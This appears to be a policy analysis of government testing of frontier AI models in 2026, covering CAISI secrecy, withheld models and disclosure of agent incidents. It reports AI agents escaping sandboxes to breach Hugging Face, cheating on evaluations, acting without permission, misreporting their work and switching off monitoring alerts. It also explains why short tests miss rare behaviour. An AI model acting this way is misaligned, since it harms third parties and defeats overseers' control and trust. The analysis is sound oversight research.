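These are good reasons to keep methods, thresholds and unrepaired flaws secret, but weaker reasons to publish nothing about American models. The British government publishes test results for them, as it did for GPT-6.2 Astra in December, and foreign intelligence services can read those results. CAISI itself published hacking scores for named American models in its July report on a Chinese model, so the administration apparently did not consider such scores too dangerous to release.

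The security argument is also weak for findings about a model's behaviour, which would be of little use to criminals. The Associated Press compares AI testing with government crash tests, in which officials crash cars and publish the results. The comparison fits findings about behaviour well, but it is imperfect for hacking tests, whose results could help attackers in a way that crash ratings don't. I think a short public notice naming the model should be normal practice for findings about behaviour, except where publication would expose an unrepaired flaw.

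Secrecy also protects people who want bad news kept private. Critics fear that the White House will soften CAISI's findings to suit the AI industry. None of the press reports documents this happening, but the fear has some basis because the administration removed one director within days and Lutnick had celebrated CAISI's report on DeepSeek as proof of American dominance. Publication would protect the testers too, since a report is harder to soften when outside researchers will read it.

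The move to the White House might still make the testers better able to act on a warning sign. CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence in the summer, and Cairncross or Kratsios can get a worrying result to the president much faster than a small office inside NIST can. Supporters also hope the move will bring more money. But the public would be less likely to hear about a worrying result. That trade-off might be tolerable for an urgent software flaw, but it leaves customers and other developers without information when the problem is how a model behaves.

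In a policy blueprint in June, OpenAI called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, and its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the centre was capable of sophisticated testing. OpenAI had its own reasons to favour CAISI, which it had worked with since 2024, while analysts told the Wall Street Journal that national security officials might judge a model too risky and slow its release. Its support is still some evidence against the idea that developers want weak government testers. It is much weaker evidence that developers would accept publication of test results, because OpenAI's reported requests did not mention publishing results about its own models.

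The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) includes a proposal to improve the order while keeping its secrecy. The proposal criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, would assess the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. NIST would publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

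The extra step would take time and money, but it would provide a check on the NSA's judgement. If the agency set the threshold so high that a dangerous model escaped review, an outside assessor with clearance could object. The public would benefit less, because the assessors would also work in secret and the agencies would still make the final decision. Customers could read the criteria for becoming a trusted partner and still not know how a model had behaved in testing.

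## Testing of models withheld from the public

Government testers usually receive a model because its developer is about to release it. In 2026, two developers withheld models from the general public. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of partners in April, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, shortly before its planned release. The British institute tested Mythos Preview and published the results. The only public account of testing on GPT-6.1 Astra is OpenAI's description of its own tests.

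### Mythos Preview before the announcement

Mythos Preview showed signs of very strong general abilities while it was still in training, so Anthropic put it through the 24-hour review described earlier. Internal use began on 24 February 2026, 42 days before Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. According to a passage from the system card quoted in the forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, staff came to use the model broadly, often with wider permissions and less human involvement than they had allowed earlier models.

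Anthropic says government organisations were among the outside groups that tested the model for hacking, loss of control, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation. In its summary of that testing, Anthropic does not name the organisations or give the dates they received the model, which are the dates that matter most for government testing.

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff begin using an early version | 24 February 2026 |
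| Anthropic tells US officials about the model | No public date found |
| Anthropic tells British officials | No public date found |
| The British institute gets access | No public date found, but before general partners according to press and legal accounts |
| CAISI gets access | No public date found, but by July 2026 |
| METR and the research group Epoch AI test the model | Before 7 April |
| Anthropic announces the model and publishes its system card | 7 April |
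| The British institute publishes its first evaluation | April |
| The British institute publishes results for a newer checkpoint | 13 May |

The number of days of internal use before any government got access therefore does not appear to be public, but a rough upper limit can be estimated for the British institute. The system card describes an outside test in which an early snapshot became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network. This closely matches the result that the institute published later in April, so the institute very probably ran the test. Its lightest round of testing takes at least a week, which suggests that it had the model by the end of March. Internal use would then have lasted at most five weeks, and possibly much less, before the institute got access.

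Early versions of the model caused most of the trouble on Anthropic's own systems. A tester who arrived in the first of those weeks could have worked with one of these versions, but by the fifth week Anthropic might have provided an improved one.

Even less is known about the American side. CAISI had access to the model by July, when it published a hacking score, but the score does not show whether CAISI had access before the announcement.

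Anthropic shared some internal knowledge with outsiders. The model had improved faster than the company's earlier trend, which raised the question of whether AI was already speeding up AI research. Anthropic attributed the gains to human researchers but acknowledged that it could not support this claim publicly without revealing sensitive research. It gave "external reviewers" more detail. The card's section on external testing names METR and Epoch AI, neither of which is a government body.

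Some outside testers were also short of time. In one test, the model had to rediscover five insights from an unpublished machine-learning project. It found four and missed the fifth partly because of the time limit. Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, found two. The card calls this testing "severely time constrained" and treats the result as a minimum. Anthropic chose its own announcement date, so it could presumably have given the testers more time.

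### What the British institute found

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on capture-the-flag exercises and significant improvement on longer simulated attacks. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the solver breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level exercises, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

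The longer attack took place on The Last Ones, a cyber range modelled on a corporate network. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps and more than one kind of break-in skill. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. In its card, Anthropic estimates that an expert would need more than ten hours, and says that ranges of this type contain weaknesses common in real companies, such as outdated software and reused passwords.

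The simulated network had no defenders and no security monitoring, so the result is good evidence about a small company that rarely checks its logs, but much weaker evidence about a bank that monitors for intruders day and night.

Anthropic needed someone else to run such a test because a company that calls its own product too powerful to sell may be suspected of advertising. *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, describes the institute's task as finding out whether the model was a real step change in hacking ability. The institute had run the same tests on other models since 2023, so it could compare the results on equal terms. Its findings supported Anthropic's main claim.

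The institute soon tested a newer checkpoint. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence of progress, because if the two checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence, because no model had completed that range before.

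The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the institute had already shortened its estimate of how long cyber capability takes to double, and that the two Mythos results and those of GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded" even this faster trend. The institute could not yet tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

The May test took place five weeks after the announcement, when most people still couldn't use the model, so testing can continue without a general release. But Anthropic had good reasons to keep supplying new versions, since its partners were using the model and it had a public claim to defend.

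Both published evaluations concern hacking. They confirmed an ability that Anthropic had already found and given as its main reason for restricting the model. According to the card, government testers also examined loss of control, but it is unclear whether Anthropic showed them its incident logs. The public learned of those incidents from Anthropic.

### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan, and OpenAI confirmed the decision, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

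Helsinki Times' *OpenAI cancels new model release over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal the model had scored worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. These tests measure whether a system follows people's instructions and intended goals. She said the model sometimes continued with a task without asking permission, or tried to use outside tools when that was unsafe. It was also more deceptive, and sometimes gave users an inaccurate account of what it had done. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI cancels launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after critical security issues*, reports that Jain described the same two problems to the BBC.

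The model had improved in one respect, showing less of what Jain called "laziness", the habit of easing off when a task becomes difficult. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* presents this as a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. A coding agent that never gives up is less annoying to use, but it may look for someone else's password when it lacks one.

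The findings from OpenAI's internal tests thus reached the press through a company executive. In August the company had similarly told a news outlet that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by expanding its safety tests and pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI released the model four weeks later with a full system card, which included figures that outsiders could examine.

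OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from the public. The contents page of OpenAI's card for the earlier GPT-6 Astra lists sections on obeying restrictions and on deceiving users, the two areas where GPT-6.1 Astra fell short. It also lists two evaluations by the British institute, one of the model's alignment and one of how well its behaviour can be monitored. OpenAI must have run comparable tests on GPT-6.1 Astra, because Jain compared the two models. She said the newer one "didn't quite meet the bar", but without the figures outsiders cannot tell by how much it missed.

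### Did a government tester see it?

None of the press accounts of the cancellation names a government body that tested GPT-6.1 Astra. Those that mention the British institute refer to its work on GPT-6 Astra. The institute happened to publish that work on the day the Journal first reported the cancellation. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* discusses the two models together and often calls both of them "Astra", so a hurried reader could easily conclude that British testers found the faults that stopped the release.

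The institute may still have received GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI gave the institute GPT-6 Astra before release, and later GPT-6.2 Astra. Preparations for an October launch would normally have included tests in September. But by 24 September the White House had asked OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that it had halted training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models after an incident involving a different model. If the halt covered GPT-6.1 Astra, outside tests of it as an agent probably stopped too.

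Testing by CAISI is just as hard to rule out. Its reports were halted in June, so it could have tested GPT-6.1 Astra without leaving a public trace.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) seven weeks after the cancellation. According to its main findings, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles the dishonest reporting that helped to stop GPT-6.1 Astra, although it is unclear how closely that model is related to GPT-6.2 Astra.

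Testers who receive a withheld model's successor can therefore encounter a milder form of the same fault. They would be more likely to recognise it if they knew what had gone wrong the first time. By December, press coverage had largely stopped mentioning the withheld version, and Engadget referred to GPT-6 Astra as GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor.

### Three meanings of "unreleased"

CAISI has said that it has evaluated some unreleased models. "Unreleased" has at least three meanings, so this does not necessarily mean that CAISI's testing is independent of release.

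"Unreleased" can mean that a model has not been released yet, as with GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, when OpenAI was preparing to launch it. This sense covers every model that a government tests before launch, so CAISI's statement would be true even if every model it had tested went on sale a month later. The public evidence for this kind of testing is strong, from the joint British and American tests of 2024 to the British tests of GPT-6.2 Astra.

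"Withheld" can also mean released to selected partners but not to the public. Mythos Preview is the clearest case. The British institute tested it, and CAISI had access to it by July. The restriction can be temporary. Anthropic later released a version of the model it had withheld, according to Helsinki Times. One form of a model may also be withheld while another is not. In a later system card, Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of the same model.

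Finally, "withheld" can mean *used only inside the company*. An example would be a research model that writes code for a developer's engineers for six months and is then retired without ever getting a name or a system card. No public record shows that a government body has tested such a model. CAISI may well have done so, because its agreements provide for research beyond pre-release tests, but it doesn't say in its statement whether it has. The closest known case is METR's pilot, which was not a government exercise.

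Outsiders tested the early snapshot of Mythos Preview while the model was still in purely internal use, but Anthropic was then deciding how to release it. That is quite different from testing a model that its developer has no plans to let anyone else use, and the available evidence does not cover that case.

### When there is no release date

A scheduled release gives the developer a reason to hand over the model and gives government testers a deadline. It also usually leads to a system card that mentions the testers' results. If the developer cancels the release, all three may disappear.

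Suppose a developer's staff start using a new model in April. The company plans to launch it in July and arranges a government test for June. In May the company finds in its own tests that the model often tells users it has finished work it skipped. The company cancels the launch, and the government testers spend June on a competitor's model. Engineers go on using the cancelled model, with some extra checks, until its successor is ready in October. Government testers receive the successor, see it skip a step twice in 500 tasks, and report a minor new problem that the developer has known about for five months.

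The developer in this example found a serious fault and rightly kept the product off the market. It deceived no one, but its decision also kept outside testers from seeing the fault. If developers often cancel releases for safety reasons, government testers will mostly see models that passed the companies' own tests and get too favourable a picture of what those companies are building.

Jain said OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but has "an extremely high bar" for those it ships to users. Her comments suggest that OpenAI could judge a model unfit for release but still acceptable for staff to use. The press accounts do not report whether OpenAI's staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra.

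In the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra its first *externally released* model to reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which concerns a model's ability to advance AI research. This wording leaves open whether an internal model reached the threshold earlier. A government that tested only models due for release would learn that a model had reached the threshold when customers did, or a few weeks before.

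Developers' own reporting rules can have the same limitation. Anthropic publishes a system card with each major release, and its policy requires a further risk discussion when it releases a significantly more capable model. The Mythos Preview card was its first for a model it did not make generally available. Anthropic's periodic risk reports can cover internal models, but only when the company judges that they pose significantly more risk than its public ones.

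Governments have strong reasons not to run a full set of tests on every abandoned experiment. Testers are scarce, a model with no customers can't mislead any, and a fault that has already led the developer to cancel a launch may seem less urgent than one the developer has missed. These reasons are weaker for a cancelled model that hundreds of engineers still use, particularly if its known fault is exceeding its permissions, because the company's own systems are then at risk.

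Tests could instead begin when internal use begins, a point at which Anthropic already conducts a dedicated review. Requiring the British institute to finish first would delay internal use, since even its lightest round takes much longer than Anthropic's one-day review, but testers could start on the same day as staff. Had the institute received Mythos Preview on 24 February, it could have completed a light round by 10 March, four weeks before the announcement, whether or not Anthropic later cancelled the release. The institute would still depend on the developer to report that internal use had begun.

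A more modest change would apply only to cancellations. A developer that cancels a model because of its behaviour could send government testers the results that led to the decision and keep a copy available for a few months. This would have required little extra work from OpenAI in September 2026, since it had already tested GPT-6.1 Astra and compared it with its predecessor.

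## How the 2026 agent incidents became known

During 2026, AI agents at several large developers broke into real computer systems or got past the controls meant to contain them. Much of this happened in the companies' own tests or during staff use, where the developer could see the evidence before anyone else. The incidents are therefore a fair test of whether warning signs get out of a company through government testers. Where the source of the news is clear, it was the developer, the victim or the press. No public account shows that the UK AI Security Institute or CAISI detected, learned of or published any of these incidents before those sources did.

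The table gives the dates for six cases. A dash means that the date or source is unclear.

| Incident | Happened | Developer knew | A government knew | Public knew | Revealed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's paused long-horizon model | Probably by June | During staff use | – | 20 July | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July | Early signs by late May, its own role on 20 July | By 16 July (law enforcement) | 16 July, OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
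| Access to a Medicare portal | 18 June | – | – | By 16 November, if California's complaint covers it | – |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | – | – | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta's case | – | – | – | By 26 August | Meta |
| Google's case | May | – | – | September | The press, then Google |

The government column of the table is nearly empty, but a developer could have briefed a government tester in confidence, and the table would not show it.

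### Hugging Face

The best-documented case is the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, and a more capable research prototype, both with reduced safeguards. The agents got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test.

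OpenAI learned of the problem in stages, according to its technical report of 26 August. OpenAI writes that by 26 May, agents in training had reached the internet when they were not supposed to, and that one of its teams noticed at about that time. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI shut the service down, rebuilt it with new protections and resumed the tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face began.

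Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats the events of May and June as missed warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. In early July, the managers in charge of incident response did not know how extensively the agents had been communicating with one another, so even a company that wanted to be open with a government tester could not have passed on that finding.

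Hugging Face made the first public disclosure on 16 July, when it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The company did not know whose agent it was. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The first government body known to have heard of the attack was therefore a law enforcement agency, which learned of it from Hugging Face.

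OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, still unaware that its own agents were responsible, to ask as a customer whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July it received another internal alert, which it did not at first connect with Hugging Face. On 20 July the two companies compared stolen credentials and found that they matched. OpenAI publicly disclosed the breach on 21 July, 56 days after the first observation in May. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* counts the week from the end of the attack, which Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf dated to 13 July.

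The civilian side of the American government appears in the record only after that. A White House official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. The official did not say when the briefing took place. Kratsios had reportedly been invited months earlier to help manage CAISI, so the centre may have learned of the breach through him, but nothing indicates that it did so before OpenAI's announcement.

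A government test also probably would not have covered the model that did most of the damage. In an update to its announcement, OpenAI (2026) described that model as an internal research prototype it had never intended to release, so testing scheduled around launches would not have reached it. The British institute had tested GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking skills, but Sol played the smaller part in the breach.

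OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent AI safety group, to analyse the agents' behaviour only between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period includes the breach but not the May observations or the 27 June alert. For those earlier events, which matter most here, the public relies mainly on OpenAI's own report.

### The model OpenAI paused

OpenAI published its account of the paused long-horizon model on 20 July, the day it realised that its agents were behind the Hugging Face breach. In the account, OpenAI did not say when it paused the model or mention any government. Access to the model had been restored several weeks earlier, so the model's misbehaviour probably happened in June or before.

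People outside OpenAI had already seen part of the incident. The model had posted its results to a public code repository during a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had read it, and several later record-setting entries credited it. One of those entries came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating on the same contest. The contestants had no way of knowing that the model had broken out of its sandbox to share its technique.

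In the same account, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since it restored access. A day later it announced the Hugging Face breach. The two statements are compatible, because the new safeguards covered staff use and OpenAI had deliberately left them off in the hacking test. But a reader on 20 July could easily have concluded that the company had the problem under control.

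An outsider might also have judged the evidence differently. To test its new monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI rated everything it missed as low in severity. In one missed case, the model tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop on its machine, and failed only because the command timed out. The low rating may well be right, since the machine was one small part of a research system. A government tester with access to the replays could have said whether it agreed with that rating.

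### Anthropic, Meta, Google and the Medicare portal

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. The tests went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), so the public may not have learned of the earliest incident for three months or more. It is unclear how much of that time Anthropic knew about it, and a company that has known about a break-in since spring is in a very different position from one that finds it later while searching its logs.

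Meta also reported a case. Axios reported on 26 August that both companies made their disclosures in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and that the models had hacked real systems during testing before release. The developers ran this testing, so it is not evidence that a government body was present.

Google's incident took place in May, and the company confirmed it after a press report in September. It is the only one of the six incidents that the press is known to have reported first. The delay of about four months is also the longest that can be measured with any confidence. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed agent breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

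The access to a Medicare portal on 18 June is the hardest case to trace. California alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Australia and the United States both have a public health insurance scheme called Medicare, so the portal may be among those sites. A government might spot an intrusion into its own website in the server logs, but its AI testers might never hear of it unless the office that found it told them.

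The order of events suggests that one public disclosure led to others. Anthropic's breaches began in April and Google's case dates from May, but both became public only after OpenAI's announcement. The Hugging Face news probably prompted developers to search their old records and journalists to ask questions. A confidential report to a government tester would have had neither effect unless the tester passed the warning on.

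### What the two institutes could have known

The British institute was the first to publish one of the incidents, which happened in its own laboratory in late July. It had the logs, the machines and the authority to stop the runs there, none of which it has inside a developer.

For the developers' incidents, the answers to the four questions are mostly no or unknown. The British testers had access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but are not known to have had the prototype that led the Hugging Face attack. There is no public account of OpenAI's May and June findings reaching them, and without those findings they would have had nothing specific to act on. The public learned of the breach through another channel.

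CAISI's silence is harder to interpret because officials had told it in June to stop publishing, so it could have known about every incident in the table and said nothing. Developers could also have informed either institute under a confidentiality agreement. But if either institute did receive a private notice before 21 July, the notice had no visible effect, since Hugging Face investigated for days without knowing whose agents had attacked it.

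Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner writes in a Fortune commentary, *Helen Toner: the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026), that the public knows of the breach only through voluntary disclosures. She adds that none of the policies then in force for managing frontier AI risks would have required anyone to alert even a government body. The next section covers whether newer reporting laws change this.

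### California's figure of 80

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He alleges in the complaint that OpenAI told his office it had "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing". The state says this is more incidents than the company has disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers have found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

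This is an allegation about what OpenAI said, and no court has ruled on it. IBTimes UK stresses that the cases are the company's own reports and should not be read as 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The total depends heavily on how OpenAI counted, since someone could fairly describe the 19 actions in the British institute's July exercise as 19 incidents or as a handful. Some of the 80 may also be incidents OpenAI had already disclosed. The number of serious undisclosed cases could be large or quite small.

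OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told NPR that the state seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all the leading developers have found. He said in a fuller statement, quoted in the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem. He pointed to its detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying when agents depart from instructions. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to. In the passages the two outlets quoted, he neither disputes nor explains the figure.

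The state describes the same relationship as stonewalling. Bonta's office says the full extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The newspaper dates the state's investigative subpoena to September and IBTimes UK dates it to October, so OpenAI had one or two months to respond before the state sued.

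OpenAI's record on disclosure is mixed. On 16 September it published a framework for disclosing such incidents and promised to lean towards transparency even when it was unsure how significant a case was. In early October it voluntarily reported that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Bonta now cites that report as evidence against the company in the lawsuit. Developers' lawyers may therefore advise disclosing less in future, which would make voluntary reporting to governments less reliable too.

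The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests and develops models and to give up any profits from unlawful conduct. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. Courts may count violations differently, and the changes to testing and development could cost OpenAI far more than the penalties.

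The figure of 80 cases became public because a state attorney general's office investigated, obtained it from the company, and included it in a public court document. The British institute and CAISI have much more technical skill than a state attorney general's office, but they have no subpoena power and may have promised confidentiality. Either could already know about all 80 cases and be unable to disclose them. The lawsuit came four months after the breach, too late to provide an early warning.

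### Why a short test can miss it

Government testers see a model for days or weeks and run it a limited number of times, while a developer's staff may run it constantly. If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs on average, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That chance is about 11.5% for 122 runs, the number in the British institute's July exercise. Over 30,000 internal runs, the developer should see the behaviour about 30 times. A thousand engineers who each started one session a day would reach 30,000 runs in a month.

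| Runs | Chance of seeing the behaviour at least once | Average number of times it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 4.2% | 0.04 |
| 122 | 11.5% | 0.12 |
| 475 | 38% | 0.5 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 30,000 | Almost 100% | 30 |

The institute spread its 122 runs over seven models. Mythos 5 had the most, with 43, so the first row is closer to what a tester of a single model would face in an exercise of that size.

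A clean result also doesn't rule out a rare behaviour. If the behaviour never appears in 122 runs, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that it occurs in fewer than about 2.4% of runs. At just below that rate, it would still appear more than 700 times in 30,000 internal runs.

The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- Each run is independent of the others.
- The behaviour is equally likely in a test and in staff use.
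- The runs are of similar length.
- Someone notices the behaviour every time it happens.

None of these holds exactly. Testers often choose situations that provoke bad behaviour, which makes them considerably more likely to see it. In the institute's July exercise, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, a far higher rate than one in 1,000. Tests can also miss behaviour that occurs in real use. For example, a model might use a colleague's password only when its own login expires on the third day of a job. If every test starts with a fresh login and ends after six hours, this would never show up, however many tests were run.

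In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents were far from independent of one another. They had found a way to leave information for each other, and over weeks in a shared system, later agents built on what earlier ones had left. A tester who ran the same model many times, each time on a clean, separate machine, could have missed this entirely.

The last assumption favours the developer. But even if OpenAI noticed only one occurrence in ten, it would still see about three in 30,000 runs, more than most testers would. Staff also have to recognise what they are seeing. OpenAI's staff investigated an alert on 27 June and let the test continue. The company estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Although made after the fact, the estimate is plausible because a monitor that reads every run does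 not depend on sampling the right ones.

Toner proposes running the existing pre-release tests every quarter or so on the best models inside each company. This would cover models without a release date, and would have given testers a chance to examine a model like OpenAI's prototype. Quarterly testing would be less effective at catching rare behaviour. Four rounds of 122 runs on the same model would have a 39% chance of catching a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs. Developers' logs cover far more runs, so access to them would help testers more than extra rounds of testing.

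### Had the tests already given the warning?

One could object that governments did not need to hear about particular incidents because their tests had already shown that such incidents could happen. OpenAI made a version of this point on 21 July, when it cited the British institute's finding that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could increasingly sustain complex hacking operations over long periods, and said the breach showed that these abilities carried over to the real world.

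AISI had also seen models break rules to get a better result, the same motive as in the breach. On the day OpenAI announced the breach, AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which examined whether models did this in its hacking exercises. AISI tested five models in 475 runs each, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). An automated monitor read the transcripts and flagged actions that went outside the task or broke the rules. All five models tried to cheat at least some of the time. When AISI asked them about it afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong in fewer than half of the cases.

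One run looks very much like a small version of the Hugging Face breach. The institute had accidentally set an unsolvable exercise. The model, which the institute does not name, used an outside service on the internet to try to reach the institute's own test systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. The institute believes it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

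The objection is right that cheating in hacking tests was common enough for a government tester to find with a few hundred runs, so the arithmetic for rare behaviour does not apply to it. The British government was aware of the danger in July 2026. Developers were also aware of it, and Toner calls it an open secret in the industry that such an incident was coming.

A warning that models cheat is much less useful than a warning that a particular company's agents are getting onto the internet this week. Hugging Face could have done little about a general warning except tighten its security. If it had known that OpenAI's agents were getting onto the internet, it could have asked OpenAI to stop the test or watched for traffic from OpenAI's systems. The institute also didn't publish its finding until eight days after the attack had ended. It is unclear when the institute first saw the behaviour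 or whether it told the developers privately before publishing.

More warnings from government testers might not have helped OpenAI much either. Its own staff had seen agents reach the internet in May and had traced the June alert to the hacking test. OpenAI misjudged this information, which was far more specific than anything the institute published. An outside tester who saw the June alert might have judged it differently, having less reason to keep the test running. The tester could have urged OpenAI to stop, but neither the British institute nor CAISI had the power to require it.

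## Legal reports and outside evaluators that reach internal use

Two newer arrangements cover more of what happens inside companies than government tests timed to a release. California and the European Union require developers to report certain findings to officials. In November 2026, OpenAI also agreed to let four outside groups examine some of its internal models, training records and monitoring systems.

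### What California requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage. The framework must cover risk from "internal use" of the company's models. Pistillo (2026) quotes this clause in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* as a sign of growing legal attention to the subject.

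The developer must also send summaries of its internal-use risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The default schedule is every three months, but a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the office in writing. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it, and that whole period could fall between filings made at the end of January and the end of April. The summaries also don't have to include the logs behind the assessments.

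Incidents have tighter deadlines. A developer has 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law counts four things as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
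- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

Only the last of these covers a warning sign before anyone is hurt. The definitions largely support Helen Toner's point that nobody had to alert a government body about the Hugging Face breach. The breach injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company and thereby shown a materially higher catastrophic risk. The behaviour OpenAI disclosed in October, when agents in internal use suppressed monitoring alerts, fits that condition better, though the developer is still the first to judge how much the risk has risen.

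SB 53 exempts both the incident reports and the internal-use summaries from California's public records law, so the public can't obtain them. Officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 2027, the emergency office must publish a yearly account of incidents, with the information anonymised and combined.

It is unclear whether OpenAI filed a report on any of its 2026 incidents. The state's lawsuit suggests that officials may not have had full reports. The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes the complaint as saying OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". Those communications could include official filings. But if the emergency office had held full reports on 80 incidents, the attorney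 general could presumably have read them there. Most of the 80 may have fallen outside the definition.

The lawsuit seems to rest mainly on older law. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance statutes. The state also seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation, far below the $1 million maximum under SB 53.

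### The European code

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

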